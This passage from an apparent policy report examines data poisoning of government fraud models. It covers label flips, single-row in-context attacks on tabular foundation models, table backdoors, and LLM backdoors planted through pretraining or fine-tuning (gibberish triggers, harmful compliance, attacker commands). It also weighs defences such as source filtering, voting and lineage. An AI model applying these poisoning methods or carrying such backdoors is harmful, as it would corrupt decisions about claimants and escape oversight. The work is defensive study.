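The simplest model to fool is a nearest-neighbour model, which gives a new request the label of the most similar past one. If one week and £100 count as equal distances, the fraudster's request is one week away from B and closer to B than to any other row, so the model predicts fraud. If a clerk relabels B as genuine, the model predicts genuine instead. A version that takes the majority label of the three nearest rows would still predict fraud, because the other two, A and C, are labelled fraud.

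A decision tree sorts rows with yes-or-no questions, and the training software picks the questions that best separate the labels. In the original table, it is enough to ask whether the amount is over £650, which is halfway between the largest genuine request and the smallest fraudulent one. Once B is labelled genuine, the threshold rises to £850, so the tree classifies the £800 request as genuine.

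Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, works differently. It multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In its basic form, training settles on weights for which, in every column,

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0

Here xᵢ is row i's value in the column, yᵢ is 1 if the row is labelled "fraudulent" and 0 if it is labelled "genuine", and pᵢ is the model's predicted probability of fraud for that row. Relabelling one row changes the sum by that row's xᵢ. In a table of six rows, this could shift the weights considerably. Among thousands of rows with ordinary values, it barely changes them, although relabelling a row with an extreme value has a larger effect.

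### Scattered errors

Some kinds of false labels harm linear models more than they harm more complex ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on two collections of small images in which 5 to 20 percent of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression and another linear model lost clearly more accuracy than a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The forest never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. Each tree trains on a different random sample of rows, so the trees tend to make different mistakes, and the vote cancels out most of them.

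Tabular foundation models also cope well with scattered errors. Developers train such a model in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. It then makes a prediction about a new row by reading it alongside a set of labelled example rows, known as its context, so the user does not have to train anything. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, TabPFN and TabICL, on records of computer-network traffic, giving them 2,000 labelled rows at a time. The researchers relabelled some malicious traffic as harmless. At a poisoning level of 10 percent, both models still classified more than 99 percent of one dataset's test rows correctly. At 20 percent, TabPFN stayed at about 99 percent, while TabICL fell to 88 percent and varied widely between trials.

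Choosing the rows carefully helps an attacker somewhat. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others, which lowered the accuracy of three such models by about 3 to 4 percentage points. When they put mislabelled rows at the centre of a class, accuracy barely changed. An agency that monitored only overall accuracy might reasonably conclude from such results that a few bad rows pose little risk.

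### One copy of one person's row

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studied the attack that this agency would miss. For each of 1,480 target rows from 30 public datasets, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. Each context had at most 2,400 rows. The results include only targets that a model had classified correctly before the attack, about 1,300 for each foundation model. Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows, including CatBoost, which adds trees in sequence to correct the errors of earlier ones.

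| Model | Flipped by one copy | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

A control arm used the same copies with the true label. These flipped only one target across all the datasets, models and numbers of copies, so the wrong label caused the flips, not the duplication itself. Adding a correctly labelled copy also fixed about four in five of the predictions that the foundation models had originally got wrong.

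Accuracy on the other test rows hardly changed. Alparslan measured it with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For the foundation models, the AUC moved by at most 0.001 on average and by about 0.01 on the worst dataset. A routine performance report would not show a change that small.

The random forest was steady against scattered errors but did worst here because of how its trees are trained. The software draws each tree's sample from the table with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. A given row is left out with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for a table of any realistic size n, so roughly 63 of the 100 trees train on the false copy. With the default settings, the software keeps splitting the rows until every final group has only one label. The copy matches the target in every column,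 so in those trees the target lands in the copy's group and gets its label. About 63 trees therefore vote for the wrong label, which is enough to change the forest's prediction. Only 16 of the 1,235 targets were still classified correctly after one false copy was added, and each of them had a genuine duplicate with the right label in the table.

That also suggests a simple defence: an agency could require at least 50 rows in every final group, so that at least 49 other rows could outweigh the copy. Alparslan ran every model at its default settings and notes that the models might flip less often with more conservative settings.

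TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of the context rows, giving more weight to those it scores as more relevant. When one false copy flipped a target's prediction, the copy held an average of 31 percent of the weight, less than a majority, but it also raised the weight of genuine rows with the wrong label from 11 percent to 45. With three copies, the copies alone held 72 percent. TabICL is affected in a different way. It turns each row into a list of numbers and picks, roughly, the class whose average list is most similar to the target's. A false copy hardly changes the averages, but it pulls the target's list towards the wrong class's average.

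The averages hide large differences between datasets. On one credit dataset, a single mislabelled copy flipped only 3 percent of targets in TabICL and 15 percent in TabPFN, but three copies flipped 90 and 73 percent. Logistic regression was also vulnerable on a dataset of card payments, where five copies flipped 56 percent of its predictions. Only about one payment in 500 was fraudulent, so each context contained four real frauds, fewer than the five copies of an honest payment labelled "fraudulent". Benefit fraud is also rare, so with a linear model it may be easier to get an honest claimant flagged than a fraudster cleared.

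Switching to logistic regression would help an agency resist an attack on a few people, but the agency would make more mistakes across the whole population. Without any attack, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.885, compared with about 0.96 for the foundation models.

### Rows that disappear after the prediction

Tabular foundation models differ in when a poisoned row can affect them. A poisoned row affects a trained model only if it is in the table when training starts, and a careful agency keeps a copy of that table. Some data platforms now let an organisation run a foundation model directly on its table of current records. Alparslan calls this a live context, in which a new row affects the next prediction.

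Suppose a caseworker who records the outcomes of past requests also has a request of their own waiting. At 10:00 they enter a copy of it as an old case with the outcome "genuine". At 10:01 the model scores the real request, and at 10:02 they delete the copy. A backup made that night would contain the approval but not the row that produced it. Nobody could reproduce the decision from the request and the model alone, because it also depended on what the table contained at 10:01. Lineage for a live context therefore has to cover each prediction separately, and Alparslan recommends logging the context behind every prediction, with its source.

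An agency that records provenance only for "training data" could miss the data in a model's context. The EU's AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, and input data as data from which a system produces an output. A context resembles both because it supplies examples, as training data does, but doesn't change the parameters. Alparslan leaves the classification to lawyers.

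Alparslan also proposes searching the context for an exact duplicate of each row before making a prediction for it, a check that needs no model. This found every poisoned row in the experiment. With no attack under way, it still flagged about 2 percent of rows on average, and 29 percent on a mammography dataset with many repeated values, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. The check also detects only exact copies, so a table that passes it may still be poisoned.

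### Backdoors in tables

A backdoor needs more rows than an attack on one person, but many people can use it. Nassiri and colleagues planted one using 10 of 2,000 rows. When the trigger was present, TabPFN and TabICL classified between 96 and 100 percent of malicious traffic as harmless, and they stayed as accurate as before on ordinary rows. As a control, the researchers trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, on clean data. Its backdoor success rate was therefore zero, which is not evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors.

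In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned the training data of XGBoost and three neural networks. Their five datasets included census records on income, a bank's marketing data and card payments. Earlier attacks on tables had mostly altered numbers, but this one could also change categories, such as a person's occupation, which make up much of a benefit file. With 1 percent of the training rows poisoned, the models gave rows containing the trigger the attacker's chosen label more than 90 percent of the time in most tests, while accuracy on clean rows stayed about the same. XGBoost was as vulnerable as the neural networks, even though the researchers had designed the trigger using a different model.

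Nassiri and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows go into the context. Filling up to a fifth of the context with cases close to the border between the two classes had no consistent effect on accuracy. This is mildly reassuring about a supplier who sends true records but picks which ones to send. However, the researchers tested only one way of choosing rows, on two datasets where the models were already almost always right.

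### Case notes and other text

Agencies also hold free text, such as caseworkers' notes and letters from claimants. Researchers used to describe the danger to language models as the percentage of training data an attacker had to control, for example 0.1 percent. If that were the right measure, large models would be harder to attack, because 0.1 percent of a very large collection is still a lot of text.

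Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

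Few agencies train a language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of their own examples. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They tested only simple behaviours and did not establish whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

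In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training text of three models and then trained them, on clean data, to operate a computer. The backdoor, which made a model run an attacker's command, survived the clean training. It fired at least once in 32 attempts on 13 percent of test prompts for the smallest model and 93 percent for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size for poison that taught a general preference for one name over another. After later training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15 percent of the effect, while one with 65 million kept about 40 percent. Perhaps ordinary examples correct a general preference but leave a backdoor in place because they never contain its rare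 trigger.

The 250 figure does not hold in every case. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor meant to make a model misuse its software tools. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poisoned examples made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), one model needed between 400 and 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, while another reached a success rate of only 43 percent with 3,000 in a training set of 30,000. Success also depends on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent when the choice of examples varied but their number did not.

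A sensible working assumption for an agency that fine-tunes a model on case notes is that a few hundred to a few thousand poisoned notes could compromise the model, however many clean notes the agency has. A caseworker who writes ten notes a day produces 1,000 in twenty working weeks. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the closest published match, a backdoor attack on models that read clinicians' notes.

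### From benchmarks to benefit files

None of the experiments on tabular data used benefit, tax or police files. These files differ from public datasets in ways that sometimes help the attacker and sometimes help the agency.

Validity rules protect the agency only against clumsy attacks. One of the triggers Nassiri and colleagues used set some columns to ten standard deviations above the average. If claimants' average age were 40 with a standard deviation of 12, the trigger would make a claimant 160 years old, and a basic range check would reject the entry. Tajalli and colleagues kept every value within its normal range, so a range check alone would have accepted their rows. Identity checks make it harder to copy a row, because the second claim must also be tied to a person. But they don't stop an official from entering the wrong outcome on an existing case, as Lopez did.

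A large table offers less protection than one might hope. Alparslan cut every dataset to at most 3,000 rows, whereas DWP paid 1.4 million advances in a single year. If a backdoor in a table of that size needed 1 percent of the rows, the attacker would have to falsify 14,000 requests, far more than Lopez managed. But Tajalli and colleagues varied the share of poisoned rows, not the number, and did not look for the smallest number that works in a table that large. In an attack on one person, a million distant rows offer no protection if the model's prediction follows the nearest one, but genuine near-matches do. In Alparslan's experiment, a single false copy never flipped either foundation model's prediction for a target that had a genuine duplicate. Benefit tables with a few broad columns, such as age band and district, contain many duplicates, which would protect ordinary claimants better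 than unusual ones but would also constantly set off the duplicate check.

A false row in a working copy of a database can affect the model only if it is still there when the agency extracts its training table, and refreshing the copy from the original database may remove it first. Once in the table, the row is used again each time the agency retrains on the same rows. To test whether changing data would remove a backdoor, Tajalli and colleagues altered a quarter of the columns in a quarter of the training rows and then retrained. The backdoor's success rate fell to between 19 and 24 percent for one neural network but stayed above 90 percent for another. They suggest scheduled retraining as a possible remedy, but these results are too uneven for an agency to rely on it.

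Attackers also know less than researchers do. Alparslan assumed that the attacker knew every value in the target row, which is plausible for someone's own application. But a caseworker may not see values that the agency calculates, such as the number of earlier claims from the same address, and DWP publishes almost nothing about its training data. Hiding the rest of the table gives less protection. When Tajalli and colleagues let the attacker see only a tenth of the data, the attack still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on the three largest datasets, though its success rate fell to between 88 and 95 percent on the census data and between 52 and 83 percent on the bank's. Claimants also can't use a trigger unless they control the columns it uses, and in a benefit file some of those, such as date of birth, may come from another agency.

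An agency can measure the combined effect of these differences with an isolated copy of its own training table. It can relabel one row or insert a false duplicate, retrain the model and count how many decisions change.

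## Does using many agencies and contractors make poisoning easier or harder?

The attacks described so far put false rows into a single table. Governments often build such a table from the records of many sources (agencies, offices or contractors), and each additional source gives an attacker another way to insert false rows. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 agencies has an independent 2 percent chance of a corrupt insider or a stolen password in a given year. The chance of exposure is then 2 percent for a model trained on one agency's records and 33 percent for a model trained on records from all 20.

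The chance that ten or more of the 20 agencies have a corrupt insider or a stolen password in the same year is less than one in a hundred billion. A model builder who knows which agency sent each record can therefore compare the agencies' records and rely on what most of them agree on. If the builder pools the records and discards their origin, this protection is lost, but each additional agency still gives attackers another way in.

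### What pooling loses

If an attacker controls a share *a* of the records in a single dataset, no training method can guarantee an error rate below about *a*/(1 − *a*), however many records there are. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this in 1993. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) starts from their result.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the attacker wrote 100 of 1,000 past claims, so a is 0.1. Among the 900 honest claims, 100 come from people who recently moved house, and all 100 are genuine. The attacker's 100 claims are also from recent movers, but the attacker labels them all fraudulent. The table now holds 100 claims from recent movers with each label, and nothing in it shows which 100 are false. A model that learns the wrong label will misjudge every future honest claim from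 a recent mover, which is one honest claim in nine, or 0.1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 11 percent. The tie would remain with ten times as many records if the attacker still wrote 10 percent of them.

Now suppose ten agencies sent 100 records each and the attacker controls one agency. Each of the nine honest agencies has about 11 genuine claims from recent movers, while the tenth has 100 fraudulent ones. The false records are the same as before, but anyone who sorts the table by agency will see them.

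Konstantinov and colleagues proved that this works in general. In their setting, every source supplies m records and all honest sources draw from the same population. The attacker knows all the data and the training method, and can rewrite everything that the corrupt sources send. Their first theorem says that if fewer than half the sources are corrupt, there is a training method whose error approaches that of the best available model as m grows. The excess over that best error is of order

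1/√(km) + a/√m

where k is the number of clean sources and a is now the share of sources that are corrupt, not the share of records. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from km clean records. The second is the cost of the attack.

If 20 agencies hold 10,000 records each and two of them are corrupt, the first term is 1/√180,000, or about 0.0024, and the second is 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001. For an honest agency that trained only on its own records, the figure would be 1/√10,000, or 0.01. These figures leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison and are not error rates. The comparison suggests that an honest agency does about three times better by sharing, even with two corrupt partners.

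The theorem's constants make sharing look somewhat less attractive. Its first term has a factor of 2 and its second a factor of 6, while the usual bound for one agency alone has a factor of 2. With these factors included, the bound for the 20 agencies is about half the bound for one agency, rather than a third. With five corrupt agencies, it is no better than the bound for one agency. So the method works in the long run with up to nine corrupt agencies out of 20, but at any given number of records, there is a proven benefit only with up to about four.

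The theorem's bound also depends on whether the attacker is limited to particular agencies or can read everyone's data before choosing which two to corrupt, as the administrator of a shared platform might. For the second kind of attacker, the proven bound uses the fourth root of a instead of a, which raises the second term from 0.001 to about 0.0056. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would lower it again.

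### Comparing agencies in pairs

The method behind the theorem is a filter that runs before training. It uses a distance between two datasets called the discrepancy. A model of the kind the agency plans to train may have different error rates on the two datasets, and the discrepancy is the largest such difference across all models of that kind. If it is small, it hardly matters which of the two datasets the model learns from.

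A model builder can find the discrepancy between the two datasets without trying every model, by reversing all the labels in one dataset, merging it with the other and training a classifier on the result. If the original datasets agreed, similar cases now carry opposite labels, so the classifier can do little better than chance. If the datasets are the same size and the classifier reaches 64 percent accuracy, the discrepancy is at least 0.28 (2 × 0.64 − 1).

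The filter compares every pair of agencies, which means 190 comparisons for 20 agencies. It keeps an agency if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold. The model builder then merges the remaining agencies' records and trains as usual. Honest agencies pass because they are in the majority and, given enough records, resemble one another. A corrupt agency can also pass, but only if its records are close to those of at least one honest agency, which limits the harm they can do. The model builder doesn't need to know how many agencies are corrupt.

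The order of these steps matters because, according to the second theorem, a model builder who merges the sources first loses the guarantee, even with a training method designed to resist bad data. With two corrupt agencies out of 20, for some population and some attack, the error exceeds 1.4 percent more than one time in 20, however many records the agencies send. The defence therefore depends on a column recording where each row came from. SSA would struggle to fill in that column, because its auditors could not get a complete list of the outside parties sending it data.

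A third theorem shows that more sources cannot replace more records per source. If the corrupt share stays fixed, the error cannot in general fall faster than a/m, even with an unlimited number of sources. Suppose the same 200,000 records came from 2,000 local offices with 100 records each, and a tenth of the offices were corrupt. In the first theorem's formula, the first term stays at 0.0024, but the second rises from 0.001 to 0.01. An honest office with only 100 records can look odd by chance, so a corrupt one can look just as odd without standing out.

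Researchers found the same pattern in a simpler task, estimating how often each value occurs, such as the share of claims that give each reason for needing money. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) illustrates this with three large batches of records, one of which is corrupt, though nobody knows which. An analyst can calculate the shares in each batch, find the two batches whose shares are closest, and average them. At least one of those two batches is uncorrupted, and the other has similar shares, so the average is nearly right.

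Qiao and Valiant (2017) showed in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that, however many batches there are, the lowest achievable error is of the order of the corrupt share divided by the square root of the number of records in a batch, plus an allowance for how much honest batches differ. If half or more of the batches are corrupt, the task is impossible, because the attacker can invent a second population that is as well supported as the real one. Their methods were too slow for most uses, and the guarantee for the main one covered only a corrupt share below 1 in 900. Jain and Orlitsky's method runs in a fraction of a second. On simulated data with up to 49 percent of batches corrupt, it did nearly as well as a method that was given the list of batches to ignore.

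### Where the filter falls short

The filter of Konstantinov and colleagues does much less in practice than in theory. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) tested it on five datasets, and on four of them the results were almost the same as with no filtering. The problem is the threshold, which comes from the proof and is very cautious. For 20 agencies with 10,000 records each and ten numerical columns, the threshold is about 0.28, so the filter would keep a corrupt agency unless some model's error rate on that agency's records differed by more than 28 percentage points from its rate on other agencies' records. Lowering the threshold to 5 points would take about 460,000 records from each agency, which is fewer than the number of advances DWP pays in a year but more than a county pays.

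FLEA replaces the threshold with a ranking. For each source, the software lists its distances to all the sources from smallest to largest and takes the one just past the middle. It then keeps the sources with the smallest middle distances, just over half of the total. The distance includes the discrepancy and two other measures. One is how much a model's treatment of two groups, such as men and women, could differ between the two datasets, and the other compares the sizes of those groups in each dataset.

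One of the test datasets has 6,171 criminal cases from Broward County, Florida, each labeled by whether the defendant reoffended within two years. These are administrative records, but Iofinova and colleagues created the "sources" by splitting the training data at random into five parts and corrupting two. They tried ten kinds of corruption, such as reversing labels or copying the label into the column for sex, and reported the worst result. When they trained on all five parts merged, accuracy fell to 63.1 percent, and the shares of women and men predicted to reoffend differed by 21 percentage points. With FLEA, accuracy was 65.9 percent and the gap was 5.5 points. A model trained only on the clean parts reached 66.2 percent and 3.8 points.

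Corrupt agencies that work together can exploit any filter that scores one source at a time. Suppose each agency reports the averages of 100 columns from 10,000 records, in units of each column's standard deviation. Chance puts each average off by about 0.01, and over 100 columns those errors combine to put the agency's report a distance of about 0.1 from the truth. A corrupt agency can therefore report 99 columns accurately, shift the last by 0.1, and be no further from the truth overall than an honest agency. If two of 20 agencies shift the same column this way, the combined average moves by 0.01, ten times what the best possible method would allow.

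Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) proved in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* that every score-based filter has this weakness when there are at least as many columns as sources, and they name the 2020 filter as an example. Their alternative examines all the sources together to find a column, or a combination of columns, in which the sources vary more than chance would explain. It then removes the sources that contribute most to the excess variation until the excess disappears.

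A minority of corrupt suppliers can always do some damage, whatever the method. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, consider an attacker who wants the model to misjudge one chosen case. Suppose that with honest data the model would get that case wrong with probability e, depending on which records happened to come in. Their general bound implies that an attacker who controls a suitable share a of the suppliers can raise this to about e^(1−a). If e is 5 percent, control of two suppliers out of 20 raises it to 6.7 percent, and control of nine raises it to 19 percent. (The paper's separate theorem about a single case states a larger increase, but that cannot be right for a case the model never gets wrong, so the general bound is safer.)

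The attacker does this using only records that an honest supplier could have sent. Before submitting each record, the attacker simulates the rest of the data collection and training. If the simulated model misjudges the chosen case, the attacker sends the record. Otherwise, the attacker draws another record and repeats the simulation. Checking individual records does not reveal the attack, because the bias lies in which records the attacker chose. This does not contradict the first theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues, since the damage shrinks as the model's ordinary error shrinks. The attack is also difficult, because the attacker has to know the training method and be able to generate realistic records from all the other suppliers. Nassiri and colleagues tried a simpler way of selecting genuine rows, which had no consistent effect.

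### One contractor behind eleven agencies

All these guarantees depend on how many sources are corrupt, and the number of separate agencies is a poor guide to that. If 11 of the 20 agencies send their records through the same data-processing contractor, one dishonest employee of the contractor with access to all 11 feeds can corrupt 55 percent of the sources at once. The theorem then no longer applies, and using the filter may be worse than using none. The 11 altered datasets resemble one another and are in the majority, so the filter can keep them and reject the nine honest ones. In the invented figures at the start, the chance of half the agencies being corrupted in one year was negligible. If the contractor has the same 2 percent chance of a corrupt insider as each agency, that chance rises to at least 2 percent.

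The example is not far-fetched, since the Akhter brothers' employer alone served dozens of federal agencies.

A shared upstream database causes the same problem for a single column. If 20 agencies all copy dates of death from SSA, they have only one source for those dates. If they had copied the 6,000 false deaths of April 2025, their records would have matched, and a comparison between agencies would have seemed to confirm the false dates.

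A model builder can test for the problem by listing every company, platform and upstream database that could alter the records, and counting how many of the 20 sources each could reach. The theorem still holds if any one of them turns corrupt, as long as each can reach fewer than ten sources. If one can reach ten or more, the model builder can treat everything it handles as a single source. Merging the contractor's 11 agencies into one source and keeping a sample of 10,000 records from it leaves ten sources, at most one of them corrupt through the contractor. The two terms in the formula become 0.0033 and 0.001, still well below the 0.01 for one agency alone. This requires discarding 100,000 records, and the model builder must know about the contractor.

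If most of the data may be corrupt and no regrouping helps, a small trusted sample can help to choose between rival accounts of the data. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes this approach, which Moses Charikar and colleagues introduced as semi-verified learning. The method combines a few records known to be clean with a large dataset in which only a small fraction of records are clean. An agency could obtain the trusted sample by having its own staff, rather than the contractor, check a few hundred cases against the original paperwork. The remaining error depends mainly on how much of the large dataset is clean, and typically doesn't shrink as the trusted sample grows.

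### Agencies that serve different people

The first theorem also assumes that honest sources draw from the same population, but government agencies rarely do. A benefits office in a university town sees different claimants from one in a former mining district, and a veterans' agency serves a different group again. A filter that looks for unusual sources may drop an honest agency because its clients are unusual, and the model will then learn nothing from their records. The people left out may well be the same ones that strict name matching leaves out.

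In the worst case, no method can tell an unusual honest source from a corrupt one. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (2018) shows why. Suppose only two of 20 agencies handle a certain type of case, and one labels it "eligible" while the other labels it "not eligible". One of them is lying, but the data would look the same whichever one it was, and the other 18 agencies have no such cases to compare. A single shared model must give one answer, which may be wrong. Training a separate model for each agency can still work, because an honest agency's model has to be right only about the cases that agency sees.

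Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) also proved, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, that when honest agencies differ from one another, the share of corrupt agencies that a method can tolerate falls below one half. Tian and colleagues' lower limit on the error includes a term √a × h, where a is the share of corrupt sources and h is the typical difference between honest ones. With two corrupt agencies out of 20, √a is about 0.32, so an error on the order of a third of the typical difference between agencies remains however much data they all send. With no corrupt agencies, the term is zero. The differences don't harm the overall average by themselves, but they make an attacker's data harder to distinguish from honest data.

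Iofinova and colleagues tested FLEA on sources with real differences between them. They divided 2018 US census data by state into 51 sources, with up to 10,000 people in each. A linear model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all the kinds of corruption they tried and, in brackets, the largest gap in percentage points between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than $50,000.

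| Method | 5 corrupt | 15 corrupt | 20 corrupt | 25 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge all 51 | 74.4% (6.6) | 72.9% (19.9) | 71.2% (26.6) | 58.2% (26.1) |
| One model per state, majority vote | 74.9% (2.9) | 73.5% (10.9) | 71.9% (18.3) | 65.8% (39.6) |
| FLEA | 75.4% (0.6) | 75.4% (0.5) | 75.3% (0.6) | 74.0% (5.8) |
| Clean states only | 75.2% (0.5) | 75.3% (0.3) | 75.3% (0.3) | 75.1% (0.4) |

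With up to 20 corrupt states, FLEA did as well as a model trained only on the clean ones. With 25, merging all the states' data produced a model less accurate than guessing that nobody earns more than $50,000, which would be right about 65 percent of the time. FLEA lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, though its gap between men and women widened. The 2020 filter again gave almost the same results as merging.

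This is the best evidence that comparing sources can work on the kind of data governments hold. FLEA's theorem for unlike sources requires every honest source to be very close to the target population. If the model builder compares two groups of equal size, each honest source's distribution may differ from the target's by no more than about 3 percent of the total probability. The filter still worked, although American states surely differ by more than that in their racial make-up alone. However, most of the corruption in the experiment was crude, and nobody adjusted the false records to get past FLEA.

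FLEA keeps only 26 of the 51 sources, so when five are corrupt it also discards at least 20 honest ones. That didn't lower overall accuracy, because 26 states are plenty for a linear model of income, but the table doesn't show how accurate the model was for residents of the discarded states. A benefits agency would want that figure before adopting such a filter. It would also be better to have someone investigate a rejected source than to delete it automatically, since the source may be honest and its clients already badly served.

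### One agency, one vote

With voting, the model builder doesn't have to decide which agencies to trust. The builder trains a separate model on each agency's records, and the 20 models vote on every new case. A corrupt agency can then change only one vote.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an early ensemble defense called Deep Partition Aggregation, in which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi split one dataset into separate parts and trained a model on each. A random split protects against an attacker who inserts a few false rows, but the rows of a wholly corrupt agency would end up in nearly every part. Splitting by agency keeps those rows in one part. *SafeNet* (2022) takes this approach, training one model for each data owner.

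The margin of a vote shows how many corrupt agencies the decision can withstand. Suppose 14 models call a claim genuine and six call it fraudulent. If three of the 14 were trained on corrupt agencies' records and would otherwise have voted the other way, the honest result would have been 11 to 9, still genuine. With four, it would have been a tie. The decision can therefore withstand any three corrupt agencies, whatever false records they sent. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that this guarantee, called a certificate, is always correct, because the models train on separate data. But the certificate only shows that an attack of that size did not change the decision, which may still be wrong.

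Voting also deals with an attack that the filter will miss. A single false copy of one person's claim barely changes an agency's discrepancy from the others, but it may flip the decision of a model trained on that agency's table. In a vote, it affects only one of the 20 models. An agency could send close votes to a caseworker, since one corrupt agency could turn an 11 to 9 result into a tie.

The number of corrupt agencies that a voting system can tolerate overall depends on how accurate the honest models are. If each honest model is wrong with probability p and the corrupt models are always wrong, the majority should still be right as long as there are fewer than N(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)) corrupt agencies, where N is the total number of agencies. For 20 agencies, this allows eight corrupt ones if the honest models err 10 percent of the time, six if they err 25 percent of the time, and three if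 they err 40 percent of the time. This bound, from *SafeNet*, assumes that honest models make independent mistakes. Models trained on similar forms and office habits will often be wrong on the same cases, so the real tolerance is probably lower.

Each model also learns from only one agency's records. In the census experiment, this did little harm when five states were corrupt, but voting fell further behind FLEA as the number of corrupt states grew. Voting also doesn't solve the problem of the shared contractor. A contractor who can corrupt 11 models can overturn even a 20 to 0 vote.

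Language models trained on case notes or letters need a different kind of vote, because their output is text. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one model on each supplier's dataset and combine the models word by word. In one version, a word becomes more likely than it was in the original model only if every supplier's model makes it more likely. The combined system then writes examples to train a fresh model. In one test, all four suppliers' models learned to sort requests by what the user wanted, and up to three also learned to give harmful medical advice. The final model sorted 86 to 88 percent of requests correctly, up from 66 percent before any training, and gave harmful advice in 2.5 to 5 percent of its medical answers.

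Requiring unanimity let the method withstand a corrupt majority in that test, which no majority vote could do. The method can fall back on the original model whenever the suppliers disagree, so the defence is only as good as that model. Unanimity also gives every supplier a veto. When Narang and colleagues removed a harmless habit, ending each answer with a joke, from one of four datasets, the habit disappeared under a unanimous rule but remained in 104 of 128 answers under a rule that needed three of the four to agree. A corrupt supplier could presumably use this veto deliberately by leaving out whatever it wanted the model not to learn.

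The three-of-four rule becomes less effective as more suppliers teach bad advice. With one supplier teaching bad medical advice, 1 of 80 answers was bad; with two, 13 were, and with three, 36. The models in this test shared much of their training data, so the results are weak evidence about suppliers who collected theirs independently. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several suppliers could fake the agreement their method relies on.

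## How is the history of a record written down?

The filters and votes described above depend on knowing which agency sent each row, but investigating an attack requires much more information. Suppose an agency trains a payment model on death records and then learns, as Hawaii did in January 2023, that someone used a doctor's stolen login to certify a false death. The agency has to find out which of its rows came from that login, whether they were in a training table, and which models it trained on that table.

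The agency can use lineage to answer these questions only if someone recorded the right facts at the time. One is the source of each record, which needs to be more specific than "state death registry" because the attacker used a single account out of many. The agency also needs to know who collected the record, since the office that received it may have changed it before passing it on.

Recording the legal basis for an entry, meaning the law or purpose under which an office made or obtained it, can help auditors find false records. If SSA's software had required a legal basis for each date of death, whoever entered the 6,000 deaths that DHS requested would have had to leave the field blank or write something false, and an auditor could later have searched for either. The time of entry also helps, since thousands of deaths entered together by one office, all dated to the same day a month earlier,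 would stand out.

Lineage should also list each transformation, with the exact version of the code that performed it. If a model builder changes the rule for labelling payments, two tables built from the same records can have different labels. With the version number, an investigator can rerun the old code and see whether the records or the rule caused the difference. Lineage should also name the person who approved each step, because the official who authorised a script may need to answer for it as well as the contractor who ran it.

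Finally, every training run needs a link to a fixed version of its dataset. The description "trained on the Numident" is not specific enough, because SSA changes the Numident every day. Without that link, an agency that finds a false record may not be able to tell which models were trained on it.

### Datasets, columns and records

An agency can keep lineage for a whole dataset, for each column or for each record. Suppose a table has 50 columns and 1.4 million rows, roughly the number of advances DWP pays in a year. The agency builds it in five steps, and each lineage entry takes 200 bytes.

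| Level | Lineage for this table | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1 kilobyte | Which models used the death file at all? |
| Column | 50 kilobytes | Which models have labels that depend on the date of death? |
| Record | 1.4 gigabytes | Which models learned from one person's false date of death? |

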